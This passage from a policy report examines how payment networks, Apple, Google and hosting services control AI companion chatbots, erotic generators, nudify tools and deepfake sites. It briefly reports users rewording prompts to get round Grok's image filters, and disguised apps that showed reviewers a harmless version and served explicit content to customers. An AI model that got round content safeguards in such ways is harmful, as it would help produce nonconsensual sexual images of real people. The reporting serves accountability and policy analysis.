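Mastercard announced its current requirements for adult sites in April 2021, four months after it stopped serving Pornhub. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, presented them as a way to keep unauthorised and illegal content off sites that accept Mastercard. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union joined others in a complaint against the requirements on behalf of sex workers (ACLU, 2023).

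Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) imposes its heaviest duties on sellers that let other people "upload or generate content". The seller must sign a written agreement with each content provider and check that provider's government-issued ID. Providers must verify that everyone depicted is an adult and keep each person's written consent to the depiction, its public distribution and, if other users can download the material, the downloads. The seller must review all uploaded content before publication. If it offers live video, it must be able to watch a stream and remove it in real time.

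Other rules apply to every seller of adult content, even one that makes all its own. The seller may not use marketing or allow search terms that suggest its content includes child abuse material or nonconsensual acts. It must resolve complaints within seven business days and send its acquirer a monthly report on them. Anyone depicted in the content can ask the seller to remove it. If the seller disputes a claim that the person's consent is legally void, it must pay for a neutral body to decide.

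Visa's public statement on illegal activity has similar requirements, including records of the age and consent of every person depicted. Visa gives sellers five business days to resolve complaints, while CCBill's older guide gives seven, so a seller that takes both cards should meet the shorter deadline. Visa also bans using its network to buy content, including computer-generated content, that depicts nonconsensual sexual behaviour or child sexual abuse.

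Mastercard's broadest ban is Rule 5.12.7, which forbids any payment that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its goodwill. The rule covers products that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value, such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour, sexual exploitation of a minor and bestiality. Valve told GamingOnLinux that processors cited the rule against Steam.

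In August 2025, Mastercard's rule referred simply to "a product or service, including an image", according to a reader's comment on GamingOnLinux (2025). The June 2026 edition specifies that an image may come from life, digital alteration or artificial intelligence, and gives the unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person as an example (Mastercard, 2026).

Mastercard's rule uses the phrase "patently offensive" from American obscenity law, but it is much wider than that law. The Supreme Court's test protects works of serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, while Mastercard mentions only artistic value. Mastercard also decides for itself what breaks the rule, without having to prove obscenity in court as a prosecutor would. It can refuse any other material it deems unacceptable.

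### Monitoring and disputes

CentroBill reports that since January 2026 every new seller has needed a website scan before its first Mastercard payment. Monitoring companies must also inspect members-only areas, and payment providers have 15 days to resolve any problems. The inspections and the 15-day limit are older than CentroBill suggests. The February 2025 rules already included them for acquirers that joined Mastercard's monitoring programme, which was then voluntary.

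Mastercard has separate rules for catching scams. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* reports that since July 2026 acquirers have had 72 hours to investigate a seller after certain warning signs, such as a marked fall in the share of its payments that issuing banks approve. A lawful chatbot could show this sign if issuing banks started declining its charges.

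Visa also audits the banks. *Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight*, by Segpay, another adult-industry processor, describes a European bank that did badly in such an audit, reassessed its whole portfolio and closed many accounts. Segpay advises sellers to keep documents ready because auditors allow little time to reply. The documents should show how many people moderate content, how the company trains them and how it checks customers' ages where the law requires that, and a two-person chatbot company may have none of them.

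Visa reports that corrective action and terminations by acquirers rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024. Visa does not give the underlying numbers, and the figure covers all kinds of sellers, so it is weak evidence about adult content.

A seller that follows every content rule can still exceed Visa's limit on fraud and disputes. Visa (2025) merged its fraud and dispute programmes into one, which divides the number of a seller's fraud reports and disputes by the number of its settled payments. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* reports that Visa lowered the limit for sellers from 2.2 to 1.5 percent on 1 April 2026 and charges $8 for each fraud report or dispute. A seller with 100,000 Visa payments a month would reach the limit at 1,500 reports and disputes and owe $12,000.

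Visa's limit for acquirers matters more to most sellers than the 1.5 percent limit for sellers. Visa can fine an acquirer once fraud reports and disputes reach 0.5 percent of payments across all its sellers, and it doubles the charge per case at 0.7 percent. When an acquirer breaches its limit, sellers with ratios of 0.5 percent or more can be charged too, even if they are well below 1.5 percent. Sellers of sexual subscriptions are probably prone to disputes, since some customers forget they subscribed and others deny the purchase when a partner sees the statement. An acquirer near its limit can lower its ratio by dropping such a seller.

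### Penalties and the terminated list

Mastercard enforces Rule 5.12.7 through an investigation programme. A case can begin with a referral from the police, a copyright holder or an industry group, or with a complaint from a cardholder or "other stakeholders", which could include campaigners. The acquirer has five business days to respond, or two if a government body started the case. It must send the seller's contract, web addresses, monthly sales and monitoring reports, along with a plan to fix the problem. Mastercard doesn't require a statement from the seller, and the seller depends on the acquirer to argue its case.

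The acquirer faces a penalty of $200,000 for each seller in breach, or $2,500 a day if it can clearly prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it. Mastercard may waive the penalty if the acquirer found and stopped the violation first. If Mastercard finds the violation and the seller stops within two business days, the penalty can be reduced by up to 75 percent for an acquirer that fully takes part in the monitoring programme and up to 25 percent for one that doesn't. If the seller takes longer, this scheme offers no reduction.

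Given these sums, a bank might prefer to refuse doubtful products. At ordinary card rates, a chatbot with 1,000 subscribers would earn the processor and acquirer about $6,000 a year combined, so recovering one full penalty would take them 33 years. Specialist processors charge more, which shortens the period, but the bank still has little reason to defend a borderline product.

The seller can also lose its account. If a seller cannot or will not comply, Visa requires the acquirer to notify Visa immediately and end card acceptance. Mastercard runs a shared list of terminated merchants called MATCH Pro. An acquirer that ends a seller's contract during a Mastercard investigation must confirm that it has added the seller to the list. Mastercard can also add a seller itself if it finds a breach of Rule 5.12.7. Because registration covers the owners' past business relationships, the founders may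 have trouble if they start again under a new company name.

### Where AI fits the rules badly

Most of the consent rules are designed for real people on camera. A seller of fictional characters has no consent to collect, but it also has no identity documents to show that a character is an adult. Reviewers have to judge age by the character's appearance and description, so the seller needs to be stricter about blocking youthful-looking characters than a studio that has its performers' passports on file. Character names and tags also matter, because Mastercard's ban on misleading search terms applies to every adult seller.

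A generated face may also resemble a real person by accident. That person can use the seller's removal process, and the seller cannot use a consent form to prove that the likeness is a coincidence. Deleting the picture is cheaper than contesting the complaint, especially since Mastercard makes the seller pay for the neutral body that resolves the dispute.

The consent rules are even less relevant to text-only erotica, which still seems to belong under 5967 because Visa's list of services is open-ended and already includes telephone entertainment. Rule 5.12.7 applies to any "product or service", though its examples of offensive material are all images. An erotic text chatbot may therefore pay the same fees as a video site while posing almost none of the risks that the consent rules address. The rules on banned themes still apply to it.

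Mastercard's rules probably don't require a seller to check the identity of a customer who generates pictures that nobody else sees. The rules mention users who "upload or generate" content, which, read literally, could make every customer of an image generator a content provider whose identity the seller must check. But the duty to review content covers uploads before publication, and a private picture is neither uploaded nor published. If customers can post their pictures in a public gallery, the seller clearly has to review them first.

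Mastercard can inspect what a generator makes, because the acquirer must be able to provide a login that lets Mastercard view paid areas for up to seven days. Unlike a video site's fixed catalogue, a generator's output depends on the inspector's prompts. A determined tester might therefore get a forbidden picture from a product that hardly any customer misuses, and Mastercard's adult-content section sets no acceptable failure rate. The closest existing rule is the one for live video, which relies on real-time monitoring and removal. The equivalent for a generator would be automatic filters on prompts and pictures.

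The rules fit better when a customer uploads a photo of a face. The seller must verify the customer's identity, and the customer must have written consent from the person in the photo. People who upload their own faces could meet this standard, but a typical nudify tool could not, because its users rarely ask the people in the photos for consent. A lawful seller can comply most simply by blocking photos of real people, though that also excludes consenting couples.

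A seller who described a nudify tool accurately would be very unlikely to pass review, so these sellers have more reason than others to register as photo editors. LegitScript's *Deepfake; Real Risk* reports that card networks are paying more attention to AI image generation and deepfakes.

The rules are least clear about fiction that depicts illegal acts. A story or picture about the rape of an invented adult is generally lawful in the United States, and Visa's policy is to process any legal transaction. But Visa also bans content depicting nonconsensual sexual behaviour, including computer-generated material. Visa might intend that ban only for fake images of real people, but the wording does not limit it to them.

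Monitoring companies appear to judge sellers by how much of this fiction they offer. Feebeck writes that LegitScript flags a seller as an elevated risk if it has some fictional depictions of nonconsensual sex or bestiality, so that LegitScript's clients can ask the seller to remove them. If a seller mainly offers such material, LegitScript reports it as non-compliant. The seller of a chatbot with a few such scenarios might therefore keep its account by deleting them, while a site devoted to them probably would not.

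Processors can set stricter rules than the card networks. Segpay also tells sellers to keep incest off their sites, although neither Visa's statement nor the examples in Rule 5.12.7 mention it. If a chatbot company's processor has the same rule, the company must block incest storylines about fictional adults even if both networks would have allowed them.

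## How do Apple and Google control sexual and companion apps?

Card networks accept adult content from sellers that register and pay extra. Apple does not allow it in its App Store, and its refusal to carry an app can also change the service outside the store. On 16 November 2018 the blogging service Tumblr disappeared from the App Store. Tumblr said an audit had found images of child sexual abuse that its filter had missed because they were not yet in the industry's database of known material. On 3 December it announced that it would ban most nudity and all pictures and video of sex acts from 17 December. The app was back in the App Store by the middle of that month.

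The ban applied to everyone on Tumblr, including people who read it in a browser or through the Android app, which Google had never removed. Apple's removal of the app was probably not the only cause. Former employees told reporters that the company had been planning to drop adult content for months, partly because advertisers avoided it, so Apple may only have brought the date forward. The web traffic firm SimilarWeb estimated that visits to Tumblr fell 29 percent, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019.

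Matt Mullenweg, whose company Automattic bought Tumblr in 2019, wrote in 2022 that app stores and card companies had made it impossible to return to Tumblr's old, permissive policy. Later that year Tumblr allowed nudity again but kept its ban on depictions of sex acts.

### What Apple forbids

Guideline 1.1.4 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bars "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Apple defines this as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to arouse erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings. The rule makes no exception for adult customers, fictional characters or countries where the material is legal.

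Apple does not define exactly which apps are unacceptable. The introduction to its guidelines borrows the phrase "I'll know it when I see it" from Justice Potter Stewart, who was describing hard-core pornography in a 1964 obscenity case. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review department, has written that he deliberately kept the rules vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app and dishonest developers could not argue their way around the text. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him adding that this works only if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong.

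Apple allows social networks more adult material than other apps. Under guideline 1.2, an app that shows users' posts from a web-based service may include "incidental" adult material if the app hides it by default and the user turns it on through the service's website. X, which allows pornography, can therefore have an iPhone app. Apple may remove an app without notice if people use it mainly for pornography. Apple wrote the exception for users' posts, so a companion service whose own model writes the replies can't rely on it.

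Apple revised the guidelines again on 16 October 2026, the date given in the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). It explained the changes in a series of developer notices headed by *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Guideline 1.2 now names nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI, as content that apps must prevent and remove. Apple can remove developers from the store if they lack adequate safeguards or do not fix a violation after a warning. This affects general-purpose image generators and social apps most, since Apple already banned apps built to undress people.

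The other main change, guideline 2.5.19, deals with apps that show reviewers one product and customers another. Many companion and image apps load their content from a server, so the developer can change what the app does without submitting a new version. In a network of disguised deepfake apps that WIRED reported on in November 2026, each newly installed app contacted a server that determined whether it showed a harmless version or an explicit one. Arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened the app normally would have seen a photo editor or language tutor.

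Tsai points out that Apple already prohibited this conduct, and he doubts that a rewritten rule will help because review cannot detect a change that has not happened yet. The older guideline 2.3.1 did ban hidden features, and it let Apple remove the app and close the developer's account. In the WIRED case, Apple took down 19 apps only after journalists had given it the web domains involved. The new guideline makes the penalty more prominent but does not help reviewers predict what an app's server will send later.

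### Romance with an AI becomes an adult feature

In July 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ age ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+ (MacRumors, 2025). Developers who did not answer new questions in the rating questionnaire by 31 January 2026 could not publish updates. 9to5Mac reported that developers had to take account of chatbots when judging how often an app shows sensitive content.

Since 16 November 2026, the questionnaire has included a "Dating and Relationships" category, which covers features that connect real people for dating and any virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content". An app with either feature is rated at least 18+. Developers must make the declaration when they next submit an update or change their answers, and every app must have one by 12 January 2027.

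Apple's 18+ rule applies even if romance is a small part of the app, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The article lists Character.AI and Replika as services that the rule could affect, though Apple has not confirmed a rating for either. Appfigures, a research firm cited in the article, counted 220 million downloads of companion apps from the Apple and Google stores by July 2025. Of these, 60 million came in the first half of 2025, 88 percent more than a year earlier.

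Apple treats romantic chatbots like dating apps, allowing them for adults but not for children. An app that includes a kissing scene with a chatbot gets the same minimum age rating as an app for meeting strangers. A developer that wants teenage customers can offer a friendly companion but must stop it from flirting, which is hard with a chatbot that follows the user's lead. The rating now affects more people because parental controls use it and some laws require stores to check customers' ages.

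Apple's notice does not define "virtual companion", so it is unclear whether the term covers general assistants. A chatbot sold for homework and email may play a boyfriend if the user asks. On a strict reading, any chatbot that agrees to romantic role-play would need an 18+ rating. Apple more likely means products with a named character and a continuing relationship, but a cautious company might block romantic role-play in case the rule applies.

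Grok shows why Apple's older ratings worked badly for companions. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its Grok app, including Ani, an anime-style young woman who became more intimate as the user talked to her and could appear in lingerie. The whole app was rated 12+ at the time. App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update* describes 12+ as allowing infrequent sexual content, so a developer could argue that a character fit the rating because it was a minor feature of a general chatbot. That argument no longer works because the new category does not depend on frequency. If xAI keeps a romantic character in the Grok app, the whole app must be rated 18+, including its ordinary assistant. xAI could avoid this by moving the characters to a separate app.

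### Where erotic text falls

Apple's rules are clear on explicit pictures and affectionate chat, but less so on sexual conversation. Taken literally, guideline 1.1.4 forbids explicit sexual conversation, because it covers "descriptions" of sexual activity as well as displays. Yet the new age category allows for companions that engage users in sexual content and remain in the store. The two rules are consistent only if Apple allows sexual text that is not explicit, such as innuendo or a scene that ends before any sex is described.

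A companion company could argue that Apple should allow more sexual content. Apple's definition covers material meant to arouse erotic "rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings", and the company could say that a love scene in a months-long relationship is mainly emotional. It could also point out that Apple sells erotic novels in its own bookshop. But Apple can review a novel's fixed text before selling it, while a chatbot will keep writing for as long as the user asks. When Apple restated its ban in October 2026, it mentioned apps that generate nudity or explicit imagery but did not say whether explicit text was acceptable.

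Enforcement is probably looser for words than for pictures. A reviewer can see an explicit image at a glance, but has to chat with a bot to find out what it will write. Reporters who tried Grok's companion character Ani in July 2025 found that it readily talked about sex, and Grok stayed in the store. That is one case involving a large company, and smaller developers seem to get less tolerance. A seller who wants to keep its app in the store would be wise to filter explicit text on the iPhone and offer it, if at all, on its own website.

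### Google Play

Google bans sexual content in broader terms than Apple. Its *Inappropriate Content* policy bars apps from containing pornography or any content or service "intended to be sexually gratifying". The listed violations include illustrations and animations of sex acts, explicit text, sexual deepfakes, and apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Because the policy names explicit text, whether it covers text is less open to dispute than under Apple's definition.

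Google makes two exceptions that could matter to sellers of fiction. An app that lists books or videos may carry some sexual titles if they are a small part of its catalogue, it does not promote them and it keeps them from minors. Google may also keep an app available only in regions where it considers the content appropriate. Neither exception helps a chatbot much, because a chatbot has no catalogue in which erotica could be a small part, and the regional exception depends on Google's judgment.

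Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies the same bans to whatever an app's model produces. Developers must prevent the model from generating forbidden material and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The policy covers chatbots if conversation is a central feature. Google's guidance on the policy lists AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" as an example of a violation. The main policy forbids any such content, so the word "primarily" does not exempt a general companion app with an occasional erotic scene.

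Google has no equivalent to Apple's rule on romantic companions. Its *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* policy requires developers to block minors from apps whose core function is dating or matchmaking, and in August 2026 Google extended it to anonymous and random chat. A companion chatbot doesn't connect users with other people, so it appears to fall outside both categories. As of late November 2026, Google's *Policy Deadlines* page listed changes up to August 2027, none of which named companion apps. On Android, such a chatbot gets its age rating from a general questionnaire run by an international ratings body, based on the developer's answers about sexual content.

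| Product | Apple's store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly companion | Allowed; no special minimum age | Allowed |
| Romantic companion | Allowed, rated 18+ | Allowed; no rule of its own |
| Sexual but not explicit chat | Apparently allowed, rated 18+ | Doubtful; banned if meant to gratify |
| Explicit text | Banned on a literal reading | Banned |
| Explicit images of fictional people | Banned | Banned |
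| Nudify tool | Banned | Banned |

Apple promotes its store as a safe place for families, and one pornographic app on a child's phone would undermine that claim and hurt the company more than losing the commission. The economics of card payments cannot explain the stores' strictness, because when Apple turns away a subscription it gives up more than a hundred times what a card network would earn on it.

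### Grok in January 2026

Grok's users began making sexualised images of women and girls in large numbers in December 2025, and the app was too prominent for Apple and Google to remove quietly. Early in January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the heads of both companies. According to Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they wanted X and Grok out of both stores until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim, also made in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps that people used to lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

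Neither store removed X or Grok. In a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, Apple told the senators that it had been negotiating in private. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines, which prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, and told their teams to draw up a plan for better moderation. xAI submitted an update, but Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected Grok's update and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

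In the same weeks, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to photos of real people and blocked some image generation in certain countries. The Next Web attributes these confusing steps to Apple's letter. Apple's threat was probably one reason, but regulators in several countries were also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so it is unclear how much the threat contributed.

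The result was a partial success. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* describes a separate NBC investigation that found far fewer images than in January, but still dozens of nonconsensual sexualised pictures in a month. Some users had found ways around the limits to put women in towels or tight costumes, and people could still misuse the version Apple approved by rewording their requests. An app store can force a company to add a filter, but it has no good way to measure how well the filter works once millions of people are using the app.

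Apple added a similar procedure to its guidelines in June 2026. If a developer has no plan for dealing with content violations, Apple can remove the app until the developer shows improvement, and can remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

### How smaller developers fare

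xAI had at least three attempts, a statement of what was wrong and a warning before removal. Some small developers describe much less. In *3.2(f) triggered*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that the feedback was simply "overtly sexual". The developer could not tell whether this meant the pictures, the voice-over, the text or the relationships between characters. Apple rejected every appeal and then closed the account. The number refers to a clause of Apple's developer agreement that it uses against dishonest conduct, so a dispute about taste had ended as a finding of bad faith.

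A second complaint, *Our App Store Rejection Appeal*, comes from a team whose apps included DreamGF AI Girlfriend. Apple's staff met the team online and suggested revising the app to comply, so Apple does not always refuse small companies without explanation. Apple later terminated the account, and the team also lost an unrelated music generator that it says had ranked highly in several countries. Both complaints come from people who had just lost their businesses, and Apple's reasons are not public.

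Shoemaker's criticism carries more weight because he knows how the system used to work. He describes a termination notice to the developer of an AI photo app that named no app, version, date or screenshot. In his time, a separate fraud team handled these terminations and acted on evidence of payment fraud or fake reviews. Since around the middle of 2026, he says, the review department has issued them itself, so the staff who tire of a developer's repeated submissions also judge whether the developer was dishonest. He infers this from outside the company, and the cases he sees are probably ones where developers complained.

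Apple has reasons to be suspicious of repeated submissions, since operators of disguised nudify apps published them by the dozen. It terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse in the year before the October announcement. It did not publish how many of those cases involved sexual content or how many accounts it restored on appeal, so nobody can say how often a small developer who honestly misreads guideline 1.1.4 loses an account. The comparison with Grok is also imperfect, because xAI's app was mainly a general assistant, while an AI girlfriend app is much closer to what Apple bans.

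Large developers still have more bargaining power than small ones. Removing X and Grok would have angered millions of customers and invited a public fight with Musk, who was already suing Apple over its treatment of Grok. Apple loses only a few commissions when it removes an unknown companion app. A small developer therefore has to stay further from the limits of the rules than a large one, since it may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

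### Websites and outside payments

In its guidelines, Apple suggests that developers who dislike its rules use the web, which people can reach through its Safari browser. A companion company can run an explicit service on a website and a milder app under the same name. The website does without notifications on some phones, search traffic from the store and the ease of paying with a stored card. The company also needs its own payment processor and acquirer for the site, so the site must follow the card networks' rules on adult content instead of Apple's.

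American developers can now also take payment outside an app they keep in the store. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of payments. In April 2025 a federal judge held Apple in contempt for evading an earlier order in the case and barred it from charging commission on purchases made through links to a developer's website. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but allowed Apple to seek some commission. Under Apple's October 2026 revision of guideline 3.1.1(a), links may lead to a "permitted destination".

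Linking to an outside payment page can save a mild companion app a lot of money, because a payment processor's fee on a $9.99 subscription is well below Apple's commission, though Apple may yet win some commission on links. Explicit products gain much less, because the app still has to satisfy Apple's guideline 1.1.4 and the payment page also has to satisfy the processor. If the subscription also unlocks explicit pictures on the website, the seller probably needs the adult category code, which carries its own fees and is accepted by few banks.

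### Apps from outside the store

Since 2024, European Union law has required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from other marketplaces. Apple still checks each of these apps through notarization, which covers malware and some of its guidelines. Apple marks the rules that apply to notarized apps in its April 2026 guidelines, and the pornography rule is not one of them. Japan has a similar arrangement. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) records that in June 2026 Apple replaced the guidelines' mention of the EU and Japan with a vaguer reference to some markets and certain platforms.

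The first prominent test came in February 2025, when the marketplace AltStore PAL released Hot Tub, an app for searching and watching videos from pornographic sites. AltStore advertised it as the first porn app that Apple had approved. Apple said that it did not approve of the app, that it worried about the safety of children in particular, and that European rules required it to allow the distribution. Apple had notarized Hot Tub, but it would never have accepted the app in its own store.

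Apple's rating system now has an "unrated" category for such products. App Developer Magazine notes that the App Store cannot carry unrated apps, but that other marketplaces and websites in the EU may. An openly explicit AI companion could presumably be distributed the same way as Hot Tub, if customers are willing to install a second marketplace.

Apple can still block apps from alternative distribution in the EU on other grounds. In April 2026, its ban on hidden features applied to notarized apps, so it could stop a disguised nudify tool even though it could not stop Hot Tub for being pornographic. In October 2026, Apple said it would also block apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. The announcement did not cover nonconsensual images of adults, so Apple would need another ground, such as a breach of local law, to refuse a nudify tool whose developer disclosed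 what it did.

Apple can also use developer accounts to control apps outside its own store. A company needs an account to get an app notarized, so losing it can keep the company out of both the App Store and the alternatives. If the developer of a rejected girlfriend app keeps resubmitting it until Apple finds a pattern of dishonesty, they may lose the European route as well. A developer who plans an explicit version for Europe therefore has good reason to accept a rejection early.

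Android users have always been able to install apps from outside Google's store, and MiKandi, a store for pornographic Android apps, opened in 2009. According to Google, since 30 September 2026 apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can be installed on certified Android devices only if Google has verified the developer's identity. The check does not cover an app's content, so a lawful erotic app can pass it, but it will hinder anonymous sellers of nudify tools. It also gives Google a register of developers outside its own store, which a government or a campaign could later ask it to use for other purposes.

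## What power do hosting and model-sharing services have?

A seller that stays out of both app stores can reach customers through a website, but it then depends on four layers of technical suppliers. The layers differ in how much of the product the suppliers can see and how easily the seller can replace them.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can switch off | What the seller can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
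| Cloud servers and delivery networks (Amazon, Cloudflare) | The paying account, the traffic and any public page | The site itself, or its speed and its protection from attacks | Restore a backup at another supplier |
| Sign-in and search (Google) | The site's address and public pages, and who signs in | The login button or the search listing | Offer email login; rely on links and returning visitors |
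| Code and model sharing (GitHub, Hugging Face) | The file, its description and its downloads | The download page and any online demo | Use copies that people have already downloaded |
| Rented closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Prompts and replies | The AI that the product runs on | Switch to another model, which may behave differently |

### Servers, logins and search results

Most of the evidence on these suppliers concerns nudify tools. Ding and colleagues drew their map of the technologies behind AI-made intimate imagery from more than a hundred sources, including research papers, journalism, company policies and laws. They included a technology only if several concrete sources described its role. Their eleven categories fall into five roles:

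- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps or websites through which people use them.
- **Distribution:** the channels where people post the images.
- **Discovery:** deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms such as GitHub, and "critical service providers" such as cloud hosts and login services.
- **Monetisation:** payment processors.

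The map shows who is involved but not how much each one contributes. Ding and colleagues also found that only 5 of the 63 state laws they reviewed explicitly target technology companies, so in most of the United States these suppliers set their own rules.

Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* is an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Source code can reveal which services a site uses, but not whether anyone at the supplier has looked at the site.

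A larger survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on online harms, found similar concentration. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined 181 sites that turn uploaded photos of people into sexual images, including some general image editors that lacked safeguards. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites, and Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, served 28. Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. ISD had no evidence that these companies knew what the sites did.

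A decision by Cloudflare or Namecheap could disrupt many nudify sites at once. The disruption might not last, because the sites run on standard software that an operator can quickly set up elsewhere. ISD concluded that suppliers would have to act together. Losing Cloudflare would also hurt a site less than losing its host, because a delivery network usually passes on pages stored on someone else's server. The site would lose speed and protection from attacks but could stay online.

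Many of the sites also appear to have common owners. In a closer study of 28 busy sites, ISD matched site icons, contact addresses and servers, and found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. Ten domains used the same Vercel address, but that is weak evidence of common ownership because Vercel puts many unrelated customers behind one address. An operator with several domains loses little when a host removes one of them.

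Suppliers can easily check what a nudify site does, because the site advertises it publicly. They have less reason to refuse a lawful erotic chatbot. Amazon's cloud terms ban illegal activity and child sexual exploitation but not lawful pornography, so they are more permissive than either app store's rules.

Google can withdraw its login button from nudify sites, but customers could still register with an email address. Its search results matter more. According to ISD, the ten busiest nudify sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, a quarter of them from unpaid search results. Just over half were direct visits, which usually means people typed the address or used a bookmark. If every search engine delisted these sites, they would lose about a quarter of their visits at first, and probably more later as fewer new customers discovered them.

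Public criticism had not reduced traffic to nude-generator sites by late 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Five of the ten still used Cloudflare, and six still offered Google login.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was a website for sharing sexual deepfakes, mostly of famous women, with a forum where members taught each other to make them. It opened in February 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to research cited in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

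In early May 2025, a notice replaced the deepfake porn site Mr. Deepfakes, stating that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody outside the site knew which provider had withdrawn, or why. The mention of lost data suggests that the provider stored the site's files, since losing a domain name or delivery network would not erase them. The operators may have had no usable backup. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, which may have influenced the provider or the operators, but neither has confirmed a connection.

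Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two large, unnamed pornography forums. They treated the House vote and the closure as one event because the two came so close together. To estimate what would have happened without it, they used a method called synthetic control. They compared each section devoted to deepfakes with a combination of other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's before the event.

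Activity rose in most of the deepfake sections. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,294 more posts a week than the estimate. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86 percent opened with a request for a sexual deepfake. One unnamed forum gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week in its deepfake section. The other unnamed forum gained 103 posts and 11 contributors a week in its section for AI-generated material. Its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no statistically significant change.

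The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise. On the forum with 737 extra posts, activity began to climb in March, before either event. Image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would have raised activity in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The researchers also did not follow individual members from MrDeepFakes to the other sites, so they could not tell former members from newcomers.

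### Content rules applied to code

DeepNude, the 2019 undressing app, was a $50 program that customers ran on their own computers. After a news article caused an outcry, its developers withdrew it within days and promised refunds. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes their explanation that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high." The developers also asked customers not to share their copies.

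The same day, a Reddit user posted a link to a cracked version of DeepNude, according to *DeepNude Chronologie*. The Register (2019) found developers trying to reconstruct the program and release it as open source. In early July GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, disabled projects that contained copies. It told the news site Motherboard that it did not monitor uploads proactively but investigated abuse reports. Thalen reported in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* that copies kept spreading elsewhere.

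GitHub justified removing versions of DeepNude by citing its ban on "sexually obscene content". Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) reproduces the rule, which told users not to post pornography but added that not all code related to sexuality was forbidden. The rule suited pictures better than programs, since DeepNude's code could make a fake nude even if the project contained no nude pictures.

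Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* why AI models are harder to moderate than ordinary content. A model partly resembles content, because it can memorise and reproduce material from its training data, but it is also a tool whose effects depend on how people use it. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but has to test a model by running it and choosing what to ask for, and a few harmless results do not prove that it cannot produce something worse. Nearly any capable image model could produce sexual images after further training, so a ban on every such model would include models that most people use for ordinary purposes.

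One example is GPT-4chan, a text model that a YouTuber trained on 4chan posts and uploaded in 2022 to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. He had let it publish more than 30,000 posts on the forum. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the file available with warnings and disabling the online demo, but staff later blocked access altogether. A model-sharing site can filter what a demo produces because the demo runs on the site's own computers, but it has no control over a file once someone has downloaded it.

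Small add-on files called LoRAs complicate the matter further. A LoRA is trained on a handful of photos and teaches an existing image model to reproduce one person or style. A LoRA of an actress may produce only ordinary portraits until a user combines it with a model trained on pornography. The two files can then generate sexual images of her, although neither file is itself such an image.

### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow now

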